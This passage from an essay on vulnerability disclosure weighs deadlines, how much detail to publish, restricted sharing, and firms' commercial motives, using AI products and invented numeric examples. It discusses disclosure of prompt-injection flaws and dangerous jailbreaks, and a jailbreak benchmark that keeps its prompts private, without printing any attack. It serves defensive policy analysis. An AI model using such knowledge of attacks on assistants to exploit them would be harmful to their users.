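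Publishing a flaw may lead the vendor to invest more in security because of the bad publicity, but the evidence for this is weak. Microsoft redesigned Recall before releasing it, but Cursor shipped a weakness it had already fixed elsewhere. Rescorla argued that there is no reason to think disclosure reduces the total cost of break-ins unless it noticeably improves software over time, and his data and Ozment's conflict on whether it does. Project Zero's new policy will be a useful test, since the team hopes that shrinking deadlines will make vendors build faster ways to repair their products.

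Publication can make researchers more or less willing to report flaws. Many finders want credit and will look for more flaws if they expect to be able to write about them. The non-disclosure agreements in biology bounties seem to put some people off. But a vendor harmed by a hasty publication may treat the next finder with suspicion. Nine of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow public disclosure. Most evidence about finders' motives comes from their own comments, and people who never report anything are hard to survey.

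Some users leave when they hear about a flaw. Leaving protects them, so they are counted in m in the model, and the lost business puts pressure on the vendor. But they also lose a useful product, sometimes for longer than necessary, as the company that paused its use of Cursor probably did. They may also switch to a competitor's product that nobody has tested, so it isn't clear whether leaving makes them better off.

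Irreversible harm and the spread of attacks to other products come mainly from publishing details that attackers can copy. The possible benefits, such as later investment and pressure from departing customers, depend mainly on people knowing that the flaw exists and how the vendor dealt with it. These second-order effects are therefore a stronger reason to withhold details of how the attack works than to hide the flaw.

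### How much to publish, and to whom

A finder facing an unresponsive vendor can publish full details or only a warning with advice on protection. Suppose that full details would multiply attacks by 30 and lead 30% of users to protect themselves, while the warning would multiply attacks by three and persuade only 20%. If the vendor fixed the flaw in two weeks either way, and one unit is a month of attacks at the original rate, the harm would be

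- 12 units with no publication for a year
- 10.5 units with full details (30 × 0.5 × 0.7)
- 1.2 units with the warning (3 × 0.5 × 0.8)

A warning might put less pressure on the vendor, but it would still be the better choice unless the vendor took more than about four months to respond. These numbers are invented too, and the result depends on the warning not revealing how the flaw works. For a flaw as simple as Marimo's missing password check, attackers could use the same details that users need to block the connection, so the two options would be almost the same.

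The best combination of options differs by kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Deadline | Advice before a fix | Full detail | Restricted sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug, hosted product | Short | If users can limit the damage | After the repair | Seldom necessary |
| Ordinary bug, self-hosted product | Long enough to prepare a patch | If the vendor misses the deadline or attacks begin | With the patch or some weeks later | Distributors, shortly before the patch |
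| Prompt injection | Long enough to block the known route | Yes, on what access to remove | The technique, but not a prompt people can copy | Vendors of similar assistants |
| Dangerous jailbreak | For a public account of the vendor's response | Little that users can do | No | Other affected vendors and trusted testers |
| Behaviour the vendor calls intended | For the vendor's answer | Yes, on the conditions that make it dangerous | Enough to settle whether it is real | An expert both sides trust |

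Finders can be strict about the deadline for hosted products, because the vendor doesn't have to wait for users to install a fix. The vendor may also be able to switch off the affected feature within hours and repair it later, which shortens T before a proper fix exists. Silvanovich encourages all vendors to prepare such emergency measures, since an attacker may find a flaw first.

Restricted sharing suits cases where the details would greatly help both attackers and defenders, as in Swire's information-sharing category. Landolt and colleagues studied the similar question of whether an AI company should give a powerful model to defenders before everyone else. In their game, defenders gain nothing from a better model if attackers get it at the same time, but they gain from a head start. The study estimated both sides' abilities by asking a panel of language models, so its result is more useful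 as an explanation than as a forecast. A head start ends as soon as somebody leaks the information, and the embargo on Dirty Frag lasted less than a day.

Publishing results without the attacks is another form of restricted sharing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of tests for comparing how well AI models resist jailbreaks, recommends publishing overall scores and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Publishing the prompts would help attackers, and it would also spoil the test because vendors could train their models on them. Customers can use the scores to compare products, but they have to trust whoever chooses the reviewers.

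When a vendor insists that a behaviour is intended, a longer deadline achieves little, because the vendor isn't working on a fix. The finder should ask for a definite answer and then tell users how to protect themselves. Anthropic's exception allowing extra time for flaws in technical standards makes sense if people are revising the standard, but it would only have delayed the warning about MCP, which Anthropic had no plans to change.

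### Where the firm's interest differs from the public's

In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), Swire distinguished disclosure's effect on security from its effect on the discloser's market position. A company may keep something secret to protect users or because the secret is commercially valuable, and the two reasons can lead to different decisions. Likewise, a security firm's commercial interests may favor publishing at a different time than users' security would.

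Suppose an article about a flaw would bring a security firm $100,000 in new business, and each month there is a 10% chance that someone else will publish first and take the credit. Waiting a month then costs the firm about $10,000 on average. If the vendor is about to release a fix, users are better off when the firm waits, unless an attacker also finds the flaw. The sooner others are likely to rediscover a flaw, the more the firm stands to lose by waiting and the greater the danger to users, so a firm can sincerely cite rediscovery as its reason for publishing early when it is mainly worried about a competitor.

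A firm can also publish too late. It might hold a warning for a conference, or it might think an article looks more responsible with a fix and keep waiting for a vendor that has stopped replying. Mindgard's long wait left Cursor's Windows users unaware that they were exposed.

The firm's interests differ from users' more consistently over how much detail to publish. A step-by-step account shows off the firm's skill but mostly raises a1. Advice on which setting to change raises m, but it takes only two sentences and brings the firm no recognition. In the example above, the full account was worse for users by more than nine units, and the firm would have borne none of that harm.

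Early notices like Project Zero's, which leave out the technical details, could ease the race to publish. A security firm that issued them would have a dated public record that it found the flaw first, so it would lose less by waiting for the fix. It could then publish a warning if the deadline passed, and the full analysis after users had installed the patch. This would also give its marketing department two articles instead of one.
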